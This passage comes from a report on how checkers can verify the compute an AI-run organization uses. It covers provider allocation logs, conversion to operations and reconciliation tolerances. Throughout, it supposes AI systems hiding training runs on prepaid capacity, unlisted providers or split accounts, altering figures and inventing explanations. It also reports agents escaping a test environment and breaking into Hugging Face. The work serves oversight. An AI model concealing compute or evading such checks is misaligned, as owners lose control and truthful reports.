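The three American proposals also focus on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these provisions would require compute providers to hand over records. They could still help indirectly, because a regulator that can refuse to approve a model can ask the developer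 to sign a standing instruction before approving it.

Cloud and chip companies have reasons to oppose broader duties. Customers may move to countries with looser rules, and foreign governments may hesitate to use American cloud companies that report to the US government. Heim and colleagues acknowledge both concerns and conclude that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. But they expect little harm to competition, since the scheme would cover only customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Industry opposition can be effective. In May 2025, amid protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the remote-access rule's threshold and how it adds up linked data centers. BIS is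 accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

Providers already have some duties of this kind. Heim and colleagues point out that laws require providers to report child sexual abuse material, and that some countries require telecom companies to keep customer records for a set time. A similar retention rule for allocation logs would be a modest first step, because it would preserve the evidence without disclosing it to anyone.

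For now, the most practical way for a checker to get these records is with the organization's consent. Legal compulsion matters most when an organization refuses, but a law with a high compute threshold would miss many AI-run organizations that never train a large model.

### Ways to disclose less

An organization may agree to a check more readily if the checker learns less. The least demanding option is to disclose only a total. In the example above, the provider could report that it allocated about 48 million accelerator-hours to the customer over the year, broken down by chip type, without showing when it allocated them. A rival who saw these figures couldn't detect the spring training run. But the checker couldn't detect it either, and couldn't trace the cause if the total disagreed with the organization's report.

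A yes-or-no answer reveals even less. The checker might ask whether the customer had more than 10 million accelerator-hours in any 90-day period. The parties should fix the threshold in advance, because a checker who can keep changing it can work out the number. Ten well-chosen questions narrow a range by a factor of about a thousand. Separate answers also fail when the customer splits its work among providers. If three providers each supplied 4 million hours, all three can truthfully answer no, although the total is 12 million. The providers would have to send their figures to someone who adds them up, or use cryptographic methods that compare the sum with the threshold without revealing each figure.

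A third option is to give an auditor the full records under a duty of secrecy and publish only whether the organization's report was accurate. Financial audits mostly work this way, and it seems the best default for compute because the auditor can follow up on odd entries. It requires the organization to trust the auditor not to leak the records, and everyone else to trust the auditor's judgment.

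Some experimental evidence suggests that the right amount of access depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit other AI models and varied how much of each model's internal workings the auditors could see. More data and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups, but deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another one. The second test audited 1,500 small classifiers, not cloud bills, so the result applies only loosely here. Still, it supports using totals where the main worry is honest error and asking for detailed logs where the worry is manipulation.

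Confidential computing could eventually certify facts that billing records don't contain. It uses hardware features to hide a customer's code and data from the provider, even while a job runs. The customer and the checker would first agree on a small program that records a fact about the job, such as the number of training steps. The customer runs this program in the protected part of the machine. The hardware then signs a measurement of the loaded software, much like the signed measurement in NVIDIA's daily integrity check. If the measurement matches the agreed program, the checker can accept the program's signed result without seeing the customer's code or data.

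Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers might be able to offer this after more research and development. Even if it works, the certificate covers only the machines that ran the program. An organization could certify an innocent job on 1,000 accelerators while running a secret one on 5,000 others, so the checker still needs the allocation log to know how many machines the organization had.

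### What outside assessors obtained in autumn 2026

Two leading AI companies have recently given outsiders much deeper access than usual, though no law required it. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

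OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

These terms are better than those of an earlier investigation at OpenAI. After the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

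Even narrow redaction rights can hide a lot. In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. A company could give the same reason for redacting detailed compute figures. An agreement for compute checks should therefore let the company redact amounts and dates, but never the conclusion about whether its report matched the provider's records.

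An assessor with the same access as an employee probably couldn't see all the records that a compute check needs. An employee may be able to open the company's invoices and cloud dashboard, but has no right to the provider's own allocation log or power readings. The problem is worse at an AI-run organization, where the AI systems under examination might administer the dashboard. The company would also have to instruct its provider to answer the assessor's questions directly.

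## Converting billing records into an amount of computation

Provider records mostly count machines and hours, while the EU AI Act and similar rules set their thresholds in operations. Heim and colleagues call the conversion "compute accounting": estimating how much compute a customer used on the cluster it rented. The calculation is a single multiplication:

operations = accelerators × peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds

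The amount of computation is the number of accelerators multiplied by the time they were allocated, each chip's peak operations per second, and utilization, which is the share of that peak the chips actually reached. The allocation log gives the number of accelerators and the time, and the chip's datasheet gives the peak. Utilization is usually the hardest number to get. Avellar and Grunewald use this formula in their compute provisioning audits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list it as one of two ways AI developers can estimate training compute.

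In one of its examples, the European Commission starts from a developer's statement that training took 370,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or about 1.33 billion GPU-seconds. It multiplies this time by a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50%. The result is about 6.6 × 10^23 operations, far below the AI Act's notification threshold of 10^25. The developer supplied only the hours, so the result depends heavily on the Commission's figures for peak speed and utilization.

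### Ceilings and estimates

Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, based on the cluster's size, the rental period and an assumed speed, from an empirical one, based on measurements taken while the machines ran. Any provider can make the theoretical estimate from its billing data.

The developer in the earlier example rented 16,000 accelerators for 90 days. If they were all H100s running constantly at their 16-bit peak, they would have performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations. No real job comes close to that, so the figure is a ceiling. Assuming 34% utilization gives an estimate of 4.2 × 10^25, which the true total could exceed because the developer may have reached 45%. Heim and colleagues describe theoretical compute as an upper limit on a customer's total, but this holds only if the assumed utilization is at least as high as the real one.

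A ceiling is most useful for ruling out amounts of computation that a customer couldn't have reached. With fewer than about 13,000 H100s for 90 days, a customer can't have performed 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, however well its engineers or AI agents tuned the job. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, accepts chip-days multiplied by peak speed as a valid approximation of training compute in its *Issue Brief*. This calculation leaves out utilization, so it also gives a ceiling.

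Empirical estimates can draw on several measurements:

- The chip's instruction counters come closest to a direct count, but the provider may need the chip vendor's tools to read them.
- Memory traffic shows how much data the chip loaded. A checker who knows roughly how many operations a type of job performs per byte can turn this into operations, but that ratio varies a lot between jobs.
- Power use rises well above the idle level when a chip is working. It does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so someone has to calibrate it by running known jobs on the same type of chip.

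Power data is probably better for telling whether machines were running than for measuring how much they computed, but it may be all that a checker can get from a data-center operator.

Even a perfect count of operations gives only an upper bound on the size of any single job, because it includes failed runs, tests and everything else the customer ran that month. A measured total of 8 × 10^25 operations rules out a training run of 10^26 on those machines, but it doesn't show that there was a run of 8 × 10^25.

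### How many accelerators make 10^26 operations?

Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^26 operations. They give no peak speed. With the 989 trillion operations per second that the Commission uses, the arithmetic is:

- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.776 million seconds
- 60,000 accelerators × 989 trillion = 5.93 × 10^19 operations per second at peak
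- 5.93 × 10^19 × 7.776 million = 4.61 × 10^26 operations at full speed
- 4.61 × 10^26 × 0.34 = 1.57 × 10^26 operations

This is more than one and a half times the threshold. About 38,000 H100s would reach the threshold in 90 days, and 60,000 would reach it in 57. All 60,000 would be needed for 90 days only if each chip's peak speed were about 630 trillion operations per second, which doesn't match any 16-bit figure for the H100. Heim and colleagues may have chosen a cautious speed or meant 60,000 only as a rough figure. But a regulator who set an alert at 60,000 accelerators would miss a customer who crossed the threshold with 40,000.

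A chip's peak speed is easy to get wrong, even with the datasheet. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, marked with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values without it are half as large. Sparsity is a technique that sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. Unless there is evidence that a job used it, the checker should use the lower figure, called the dense peak. The H100 also comes in two versions, SXM and the slower PCIe, and an invoice that lists only "H100" doesn't identify which one the customer had.

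| Assumed peak for an H100 | Trillion operations per second | 60,000 chips, 90 days, 34% | Chips needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe version, 16-bit, dense | 757 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 50,000 |
| SXM version, 16-bit, dense | 989 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 38,000 |
| SXM version, 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 19,000 |
| SXM version, 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 9,600 |

A checker needs the rate of computation, in operations per second, as well as the total. Suppose a customer rents 60,000 H100s from one provider for 30 days, then moves the partly trained model to a second provider and later a third. Each provider sees about 5 × 10^25 operations, well under the 10^26 threshold. But each also sees that the customer has enough machines to pass the threshold in two months, which is a good reason to ask which providers the customer used before. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers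 estimate both numbers because of such splitting.

### Number formats and mixed chips

AI chips can store each number in 16 bits, or in 8 bits with less precision. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that 8-bit formats typically double a chip's peak speed. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic may therefore reach a reporting threshold with about half as many chips.

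An invoice doesn't show which number format the customer used. Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest format when different jobs share the hardware, though they accept that this may overestimate the total. That seems right for an upper bound, and the assumption cuts the 13,000 H100s above to about 6,500. For a best estimate, it makes more sense to ask the organization which format it used and check the answer against the counters. The utilization figure has to refer to the same format as the peak, since 34% of the 16-bit peak is only 17% of the 8-bit peak.

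Large customers often rent several generations of chips. For a mixed cluster, the Commission recommends averaging the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. A cluster with 10,000 H100s at 989 trillion operations per second and 30,000 older A100s at 300 trillion has a weighted average of 472 trillion, compared with 645 trillion for a simple average of the two speeds.

The weighted average works only if all the chips ran for the whole period. If the A100s ran for 90 days and the H100s for 10, applying the average to all 90 days would give nearly twice the right answer. The Commission handles this by splitting the time into periods with a constant number of chips and adding up the results. With an allocation log, it's simpler to calculate each line separately from its chip type and hours.

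### What "utilization" means on a dashboard

"Utilization" has several meanings, so a provider can truthfully report 95% utilization for chips that performed 35% of their possible operations.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Occupancy | The share of available capacity that somebody was occupying |
| GPU utilization | The share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip |
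| Tensor activity | The share of the chip's cycles in which its matrix-multiplication units were running |
| Model FLOP utilization | The model's processing speed as a share of the fastest the hardware allows |

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a proposal for metering rented compute, uses "utilization" to mean occupancy. The standard reading on NVIDIA chips, GPU utilization, is the percentage of time in which one or more programs were executing, according to *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the cluster-management toolkit Omnia. A tiny program that never stops could therefore score 100%. NVIDIA's "engine activity" reading also measures time, as the fraction in which any part of the engine was active.

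Tensor activity is more useful because a chip's tensor units do most of the arithmetic in AI jobs. *Workload Classification & Health States*, a guide from the Kempner Institute, an AI research center at Harvard, lists it separately from a broader reading of whether the chip's processors have work assigned. The guide quotes NVIDIA's advice that a score of at least 80% on the broader reading is "necessary, but not sufficient, for effective GPU use." A checker should ask which counter a reported percentage comes from.

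If nobody measured utilization, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default value or estimating it from power use. Most published values are for model FLOP utilization in training. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but said they were uncertain about the best rate. There isn't much data to support any default. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had utilization estimates for only 22 of the models in its analysis of training compute.

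In the 60,000-chip example, 20% utilization gives 9.2 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and 60% gives 2.8 × 10^26, almost three times the threshold. The bill is the same in both cases. These defaults also come from training runs, so an AI-run organization that mostly serves models to users, or keeps machines waiting for its agents, could have utilization well outside the range.

Developers can avoid the utilization problem by calculating the number of operations from the model's design. For a standard language model, the total is about 6 × the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation gives a total only about 6% higher. A provider usually can't use this method because it doesn't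 know the model's size or its training data. Where both methods are possible, their results tend to be close, differing by at most a factor of two. This supports the hardware formula reasonably well, but a factor of two is too large an error when a customer is near a threshold.

The two methods can also give different totals when everyone is honest. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving these repeats out of the reported total, and the Commission says developers needn't include them. The provider's counters will still record them, so the developer's figure can be a third lower than the provider's even when both are accurate.

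### Idle machines

Suppose an organization reserves 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 720,000 accelerator-hours, and leaves them idle half the time. While running, they reach 40% utilization. The checker can multiply the 360,000 active hours by 40% or the 720,000 reserved hours by the monthly average of 20%, and both give the correct result. Multiplying all 720,000 hours by 40% doubles that result, an easy mistake when the hours come from the invoice and the utilization comes from the organization's engineers.

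Like invoices, the reports that cloud companies give customers on their share of the company's carbon emissions can miss idle time. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) compared 11 providers' reports. For the main rental services of Amazon, Google, IBM and Exoscale, the reserved quantities in the calculation stay the same when a customer's processors do less work. Scaleway, a French provider, uses actual activity for ordinary processors, but not for GPUs. Even a detailed, customer-specific report may therefore not show how hard the machines worked.

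*Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms* (2025) found a similar gap in serverless computing, in which customers pay for small programs that run on request. Its analysis of 66.1 million requests on Huawei's cloud found that billing for allocated resources over elapsed time greatly inflates the billable amount, because programs rarely use all they are allocated. These programs are very different from training runs, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to accelerators, but accelerator customers are also billed for allocated resources that they may not fully use.

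### Why money is a poor measure

Dividing a bill by the list price per hour underestimates compute use if the customer received discounts or credits. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a $2 million invoice would mean a million hours. But large customers negotiate discounts, and at half price the same invoice covers two million hours. Credits can cause a larger error, because a customer that pays entirely with credits can use a large cluster and owe nothing. A provider may give credits to attract a customer, or as part of an investment in it.

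Bundled services have the opposite effect. The invoice may combine accelerators with storage, networking, software and technical support, and a contract with one monthly price may not show how much of it is for accelerators.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity, so an inspector can infer almost nothing about use from the amount paid. For example, an organization that must pay $10 million a month for 7,000 accelerators owes the same amount whether they sit idle, answer customers' questions at 10% utilization, or train a new model at 40%. Such contracts are common for large amounts of compute because the provider needs a guaranteed income to build the data center.

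An AI-run organization could hide a training run more easily on computing capacity it has already paid for than on on-demand machines. Using on-demand machines adds a charge that the human owners might notice, while using prepaid capacity leaves the invoice unchanged. The owners may even have approved the spending, since they signed the contract.

Invoices help show which accounts exist and whether the allocation log leaves out machines that the customer paid for. Avellar and Grunewald have the provider compare its computed totals with billed accelerator-hours for this reason. But to estimate operations, the checker needs an allocation log with chip types and times, and utilization readings that cover the same machines. With the log alone, the checker can set an upper limit and give a wide range below it, but an invoice alone may not be enough for either.

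### When the organization buys tokens

When an organization sends requests to another company's model, the vendor bills by the token and charges different prices for the text the model reads and the text it writes. The vendor's record lists the number of tokens for each account and model, but not which chips processed them or for how long.

In principle, a checker can convert tokens into operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that a language model performs roughly two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. A trillion tokens would then take 4 × 10^22 operations on a model with 20 billion active parameters, and 10^24 on one with 500 billion. Vendors often keep the size of their best models secret, so the checker may not know which end of this 25-fold range is closer to the true figure. The estimate also leaves out some of the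 extra work that very long texts require, and vendors may reuse stored results for text that a model has already read.

Token purchases are better left in tokens and listed separately from accelerator-hours. The checker should ask the vendor for totals by model and month, split into input, output and reused input. If a rule requires a count of operations, only the vendor can calculate it properly, and it could give the checker a total without revealing the model's size to the customer. Some vendors also sell fine-tuning, or further training of a model, by the token. Those tokens need their own line, because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as reading it.

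The organization's own token ledger can be wrong by accident. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, checked its ledger against the money deducted from its accounts with two vendors. The two records agreed within 2–4% for OpenAI but differed by 25–29% for Anthropic, probably because 58 Anthropic runs ended without a final usage record, compared with six OpenAI runs. The vendor charges for tokens even if the agent crashes before recording them. An organization that runs thousands of agents could therefore unintentionally underreport its use by a quarter, and the vendor's count would be the better record.

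Tokens an organization buys can also count toward its training compute. If it uses another company's model to write private training data, the Commission's guidelines include the operations that produced the data, even for samples it threw away. An organization that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100. It can't measure those operations because they ran on the other company's hardware, and they won't appear in its compute provider's accelerator logs.

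## Comparing the organization's report with the providers' records

Accountants reconcile a company's cash by matching its ledger against the bank statement line by line and explaining every difference. A checker can do the same with compute if both records use the same unit. Accelerator-hours work better than operations because converting hours to operations requires a utilization figure, and a small error in that figure could change the total by more than the gap the checker is looking for. The simplest method is to match hours and convert only the unexplained ones to operations.

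### The procedure

1. Fix the claim, the period and the units. The organization signs a statement such as "we used 32.0 million active accelerator-hours from January 1 to March 31." It specifies the time zone, the subsidiaries the figure covers, and whether "active" includes failed jobs and tests.
2. List every provider, account and subsidiary. Contracts, company registers and bank payments are better starting points than a list from the AI management.
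3. Obtain statements directly from each provider, under the owners' standing instruction.
4. Match the records in both directions, from the report to the providers' logs and from the logs to the report.
5. Explain the differences, using evidence that the organization didn't write.
6. Escalate whatever remains.

The statements should go to named people outside the AI-run finance function, such as an external auditor or a human director. The organization's AI systems should not have access to these people's email or storage. If the finance system receives the statements first, it can change figures before passing them on, or adjust its own ledger to match.

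The organization should also sign its claim before the providers reply. This has limited value because its AI systems can usually see its bills and usage dashboards anyway. An organization that expects a check can copy the providers' totals and report them accurately. The checker then has correct totals, but these won't reveal an account that isn't on the list or a false description of what a job was for, and a serious attempt to hide compute will probably involve one of these.

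Matching the report to the log catches different problems than matching the log to the report. Starting from the report, the checker looks for each declared job in the provider's log. If no machines match, the job may be fictitious, or it may have run at a provider the organization didn't list. Starting from the log, the checker looks for the declared job that was running on each active machine. A hidden training run would appear as a group of busy machines with no declared job. Comparing totals isn't enough, because if an organization omits a job of a million hours and overstates another by a million, the totals will still match.

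When there are thousands of machines, software should do the matching. If the checker uses an AI model for this, the model should be different from the one that runs the organization, because two copies of the same model could miss the same discrepancies.

An honest organization should be able to answer most questions about its compute hours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research is automated, says frontier AI companies probably track compute meticulously to manage costs and plan infrastructure. Large training runs need months of planning and dedicated hardware. The paper predicts that the main difficulty will be sorting the compute by use.

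### The compute provisioning audit

The closest existing design is the compute provisioning audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose for export control. The US government might, for example, let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it limits how much computation it supplies to non-US customers. Someone would then have to check how much each customer received. The audit has four steps, and the provider carries out all of them:

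1. Collect allocation logs and billing or usage records for each customer, plus utilization or power readings where they exist.
2. Convert those records into an estimate of each customer's operations.
3. Add up each customer's jobs and cross-check the total against the accelerator-hours billed.
4. Report the totals twice a year, with supporting records, to the export-control agency BIS or to accredited auditors.

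A compute check could use the same cross-check. If a customer paid for 12,000 accelerators for 90 days, its jobs can't add up to more than about 25.9 million accelerator-hours. If they add up to only 15 million, either many machines sat idle or some jobs are missing from the usage records. But both figures come from the provider, so their agreement is evidence only that the provider's systems are consistent with each other. The audit doesn't use the customer's own report, so someone checking an AI-run organization would have to add a comparison between that report and the provider's records.

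In Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, "novel" means nobody currently uses the audit in export control or other verification systems. "Medium" effectiveness means the audit gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated actor could get around it. "Relatively invasive" methods need limited or remote access to a company's facilities or systems but no ongoing access to its proprietary operational data. They based the ratings on their own judgment, not tests. An AI-run organization may well count as a sophisticated actor, so even "medium" could overstate the audit's effectiveness here.

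Reports twice a year would also be too slow. A 90-day training run that began on January 1 would first appear in a report after the end of June, three months after it finished. By then the provider might have deleted the detailed readings. Monthly statements, with a full reconciliation every quarter, would suit an AI-run organization better.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI-run organization rents 12,000 H100s from Cloud A and 5,000 from Cloud B for a 90-day quarter (2,160 hours). The checker compares both providers' statements with the organization's report.

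| Millions of active accelerator-hours | Cloud A | Cloud B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's records | 24.1 | 10.2 | 34.3 |
| Organization's report | 22.4 | 9.6 | 32.0 |
| Gap | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Explained by cut-off dates | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Explained by failed machines | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Explained by health checks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Unexplained | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The gap of 2.3 million hours equals about 1,065 accelerators running nonstop all quarter. The organization's AI systems could write a plausible explanation for almost any number, so the checker accepts an explanation only if outside evidence supports it.

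The cut-off difference exists because the organization assigns each job to the quarter in which it finishes, while the providers count hours as they pass. When the quarter ended, unfinished jobs had been running for 200 hours on 2,500 accelerators at Cloud A and 1,000 at Cloud B. Those 700,000 accelerator-hours should appear in the organization's next quarterly report. The checker accepts the explanation provisionally and makes a note to look for them there.

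Some machines developed faults and stayed busy without making progress, and the organization left those hours out of its report. The providers' repair tickets list the affected machines and the times. Between jobs, the providers also ran health checks, which are programs that test for faulty accelerators. Their maintenance logs account for another 300,000 hours that the organization never used.

That leaves 0.8 million hours, or about 370 accelerators running nonstop. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, they could have performed roughly 1.1 × 10^24 operations. This is about a ninth of the EU's notification threshold of 10^25, but more than the number of operations in the European Commission's example training run, which took less than half as many hours.

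The average of 370 accelerators is consistent with very different patterns of use. Most of the unexplained hours are at Cloud A, and they could come from a great many short jobs if the organization's ledger omits jobs under ten minutes. They could also come from 2,000 accelerators working together for about two weeks, which would be much more worrying. The allocation log and the network layout should distinguish the two.

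Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a series of increasingly costly responses when one country finds ambiguous evidence about another. Most of them also suit a company:

- Ask for clarification. The checker can put the same question to the organization and to Cloud A separately, then compare the answers.
- Investigate the specific problem. Here, that means requesting every available record for the unmatched machines.
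- Use more intrusive methods, such as inspecting the job's code. Baker and colleagues would start with the inspected party's own staff, who may already have access. An AI-run organization may have few such people, so the checker might need an outside engineer sooner.
- Pause the computing while the investigation continues. The owners could ask Cloud A to suspend only the unmatched machines, after saving their contents.
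- Apply a partial penalty, so that an organization can't build a large violation out of many ambiguous ones.

The checker should set a deadline for each response. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

### How large a gap to accept

Some gap between the report and the records will almost always remain, so the checker has to decide in advance how many unexplained hours to tolerate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) quotes George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, who told Congress in 1988 that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification" of a missile treaty.

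A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it lets larger organizations hide larger projects. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 550,000 accelerators at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center, based on a September 2026 post by Elon Musk. One percent of them running for 90 days would provide 11.9 million accelerator-hours. At the speed of an H100 and 40% utilization, that is 1.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the EU threshold. The chips at Colossus 2 are newer and faster than H100s, so the true figure would be higher.

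A better rule appears in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*: the chip-hours that remain unverified should be too few to carry out a violation. The tolerance then depends on the smallest violation the checker wants to catch. If that is a training run of 10^25 operations, the calculation for the two-cloud example might go like this:

- At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, 10^25 operations take about 7.0 million accelerator-hours.
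- If the organization switched to 8-bit arithmetic and kept the same utilization, it would need only 3.5 million.
- Halving this to 1.75 million leaves a margin in case the organization combines these hours with hidden hours elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest halving thresholds as one way to handle such combinations.
- A patient organization could spread the run over four quarters, so the limit for each quarter is about 0.44 million.

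This limit is 1.3% of the organization's recorded use, and the 0.8 million unexplained hours are nearly twice the limit. For an organization ten times as large, the limit would still be 0.44 million hours, or 0.13% of its use. The safety margin is a matter of judgment, and a checker who expects higher utilization should lower the limit further.

The tolerance also depends on what the organization promised. If it promised to train no new models at all, even 0.44 million hours could hide a violation, because small models take far fewer hours to train. Matching hours can't show whether the organization kept that promise, so the checker would need evidence about what the jobs were for.

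Allocation logs may be precise enough for a limit of 0.13%, since they count individual machines and most differences come from definitions and dates, but power meters are not. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work on Nvidia's A100 chips a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's capacity, which is possible because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. With the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the checker re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. A checker with only meter readings therefore has to accept a much wider tolerance or make a much weaker claim about what the organization didn't do.

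Setting the limit too low also causes problems. Every query takes up the provider's time, and if a checker raises an alarm each quarter over clock differences, people will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. One solution is to require a full explanation only above the limit, but record smaller gaps and carry them forward. Otherwise an organization could keep each gap just under the limit indefinitely. Even the gap in the example, repeated every quarter, would add up to 10^25 operations in a little over two years.

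### Finding compute that isn't on the list

The checker in the example knew about Cloud A and Cloud B. If the organization also had an account at Cloud C and left it out of its report, the report would be false but could still match the statements from Cloud A and Cloud B. Making sure the list of providers is complete is the hardest step in the procedure.

Baker and colleagues separate checking declared use from ruling out undeclared use. For declared use, the checker has to establish that the organization ran the jobs it described and that those jobs followed the rules. Undeclared use could happen on computers the checker knows about or on hidden ones. The framework draws on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether countries' declarations are correct and complete.

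Reconciliation tests the declared hours and can reveal undeclared hours at the listed providers, but it can't detect the use of an unlisted provider. Baker and colleagues point out that someone planning a violation will target the check they are most likely to evade, so a scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part. Reducing the unexplained hours at Cloud A from 2% to 0.1% achieves little if the organization can easily open an account at Cloud C.

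More advanced monitoring doesn't necessarily solve this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data center, so that an operator can later show that its declared jobs account for the traffic. The proposal doesn't cover undeclared computing resources. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, concludes that successful verification depends on finding hidden capacity. Otherwise, inspectors see only the compute that an actor chooses to show them. The study is about secret facilities, but its conclusion applies equally to secret accounts.

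Compute could be missing from the list for several reasons:

- The account is in another name, such as that of a contractor or a new subsidiary. Heim and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem in 2024 to link cloud accounts reliably to real people and companies, and warned that AI-generated identity documents could make it harder.
- The organization bought the compute through a reseller. The provider's records may then name only the reseller, so the checker has to ask the reseller for its customer records too.
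- The seller isn't an obvious cloud company. State of AI lists Google, Anthropic and Reflection as renters at Colossus 2, which belongs to another AI developer.
- The account seemed too small to matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers may be able to combine sites with around 5,000 chips each for a single large training run.

The checker should start by searching the organization's bank statements for payments to compute providers, resellers and unfamiliar technology companies. This search won't reveal compute that a provider gave away as credits. The checker can also ask each large provider whether it has accounts linked to the organization's owners, addresses or payment cards. A provider might refuse to answer fully, because the organization's consent may not cover an account in another company's name.

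Traffic records from the known providers may also help identify providers the organization didn't report. If Cloud A's records show large, regular transfers to an unlisted provider, the checker should ask why. Encrypting the data wouldn't hide its volume, though the organization could route the data through an intermediary.

A checker can also compare the report with outside estimates, though this is a rougher test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes a database that estimates the compute available to five leading AI developers, based on power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. If the providers listed by one of those developers supplied only half the estimated amount, the checker would have a good reason to look for unlisted providers. The database doesn't cover smaller organizations, but a checker can do a similar calculation for them. If an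 organization served more text to its customers than its listed accelerators could produce, some of its compute must be missing from the list.

### Use split among several providers

An organization may also split its use among providers so that each provider's share stays below the reporting threshold, as Egan and Heim expected. Heim and colleagues point out that a single provider can easily add up a customer's use across its own data centers, but several providers have to combine their data to find the total.

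They thought in 2024 that it would be difficult to split a very large training run among cloud providers to stay under a regulatory threshold. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if regulators set the threshold just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few companies could supply a share that large, and dealing with so many would be slow and conspicuous.

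This argument is reasonable for the largest models but less reassuring here. A run only two and a half times the threshold could be split among three providers, with each part below the threshold. An organization that wants to deceive a checker may need only one unlisted provider, whatever its share of the run. If AI agents handle the contracts and move the data, the paperwork of using ten providers may not be much of an obstacle.

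Avellar and Grunewald conclude that their audit would probably need a platform on which cloud companies share information. They model it on section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American financial institutions tell one another about suspected money laundering and protects them from certain lawsuits if they follow the rules. A bank that sees several odd transfers can find out whether another bank has seen the rest of the pattern.

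Compute providers could share a few indicators in the same way, such as a customer's ultimate owners, payment details and rate of compute use. They wouldn't need to exchange code or full usage logs. Because of antitrust law, they would probably want legal protection like the banks' before taking part.

Collecting the totals directly and adding them up is simpler for a checker who already has the owners' consent. Information-sharing is most useful for finding accounts that the owners don't know about. It would still miss any provider that didn't join, including those in countries with no such scheme.

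### Ordinary error or drift from human direction

An unexplained gap might mean that the organization's AI systems are using compute in ways their human owners never approved, or it might be a bookkeeping mistake. The pattern of the gap can help distinguish the two, but its size isn't a very good guide.

| What to look at | Suggests ordinary error | Suggests drift from human direction |
|---|---|---|
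| Missing hours | A small part of many jobs | Whole jobs, or the same group of machines each time |
| Start of the gap | A change of billing system or software | A change in permissions or monitoring |
| Explanation | One cause, which the provider's records confirm | A new explanation whenever the checker disproves the last |
| Approval | A person approved the job, but the ledger left it out | No person approved the job or the account |
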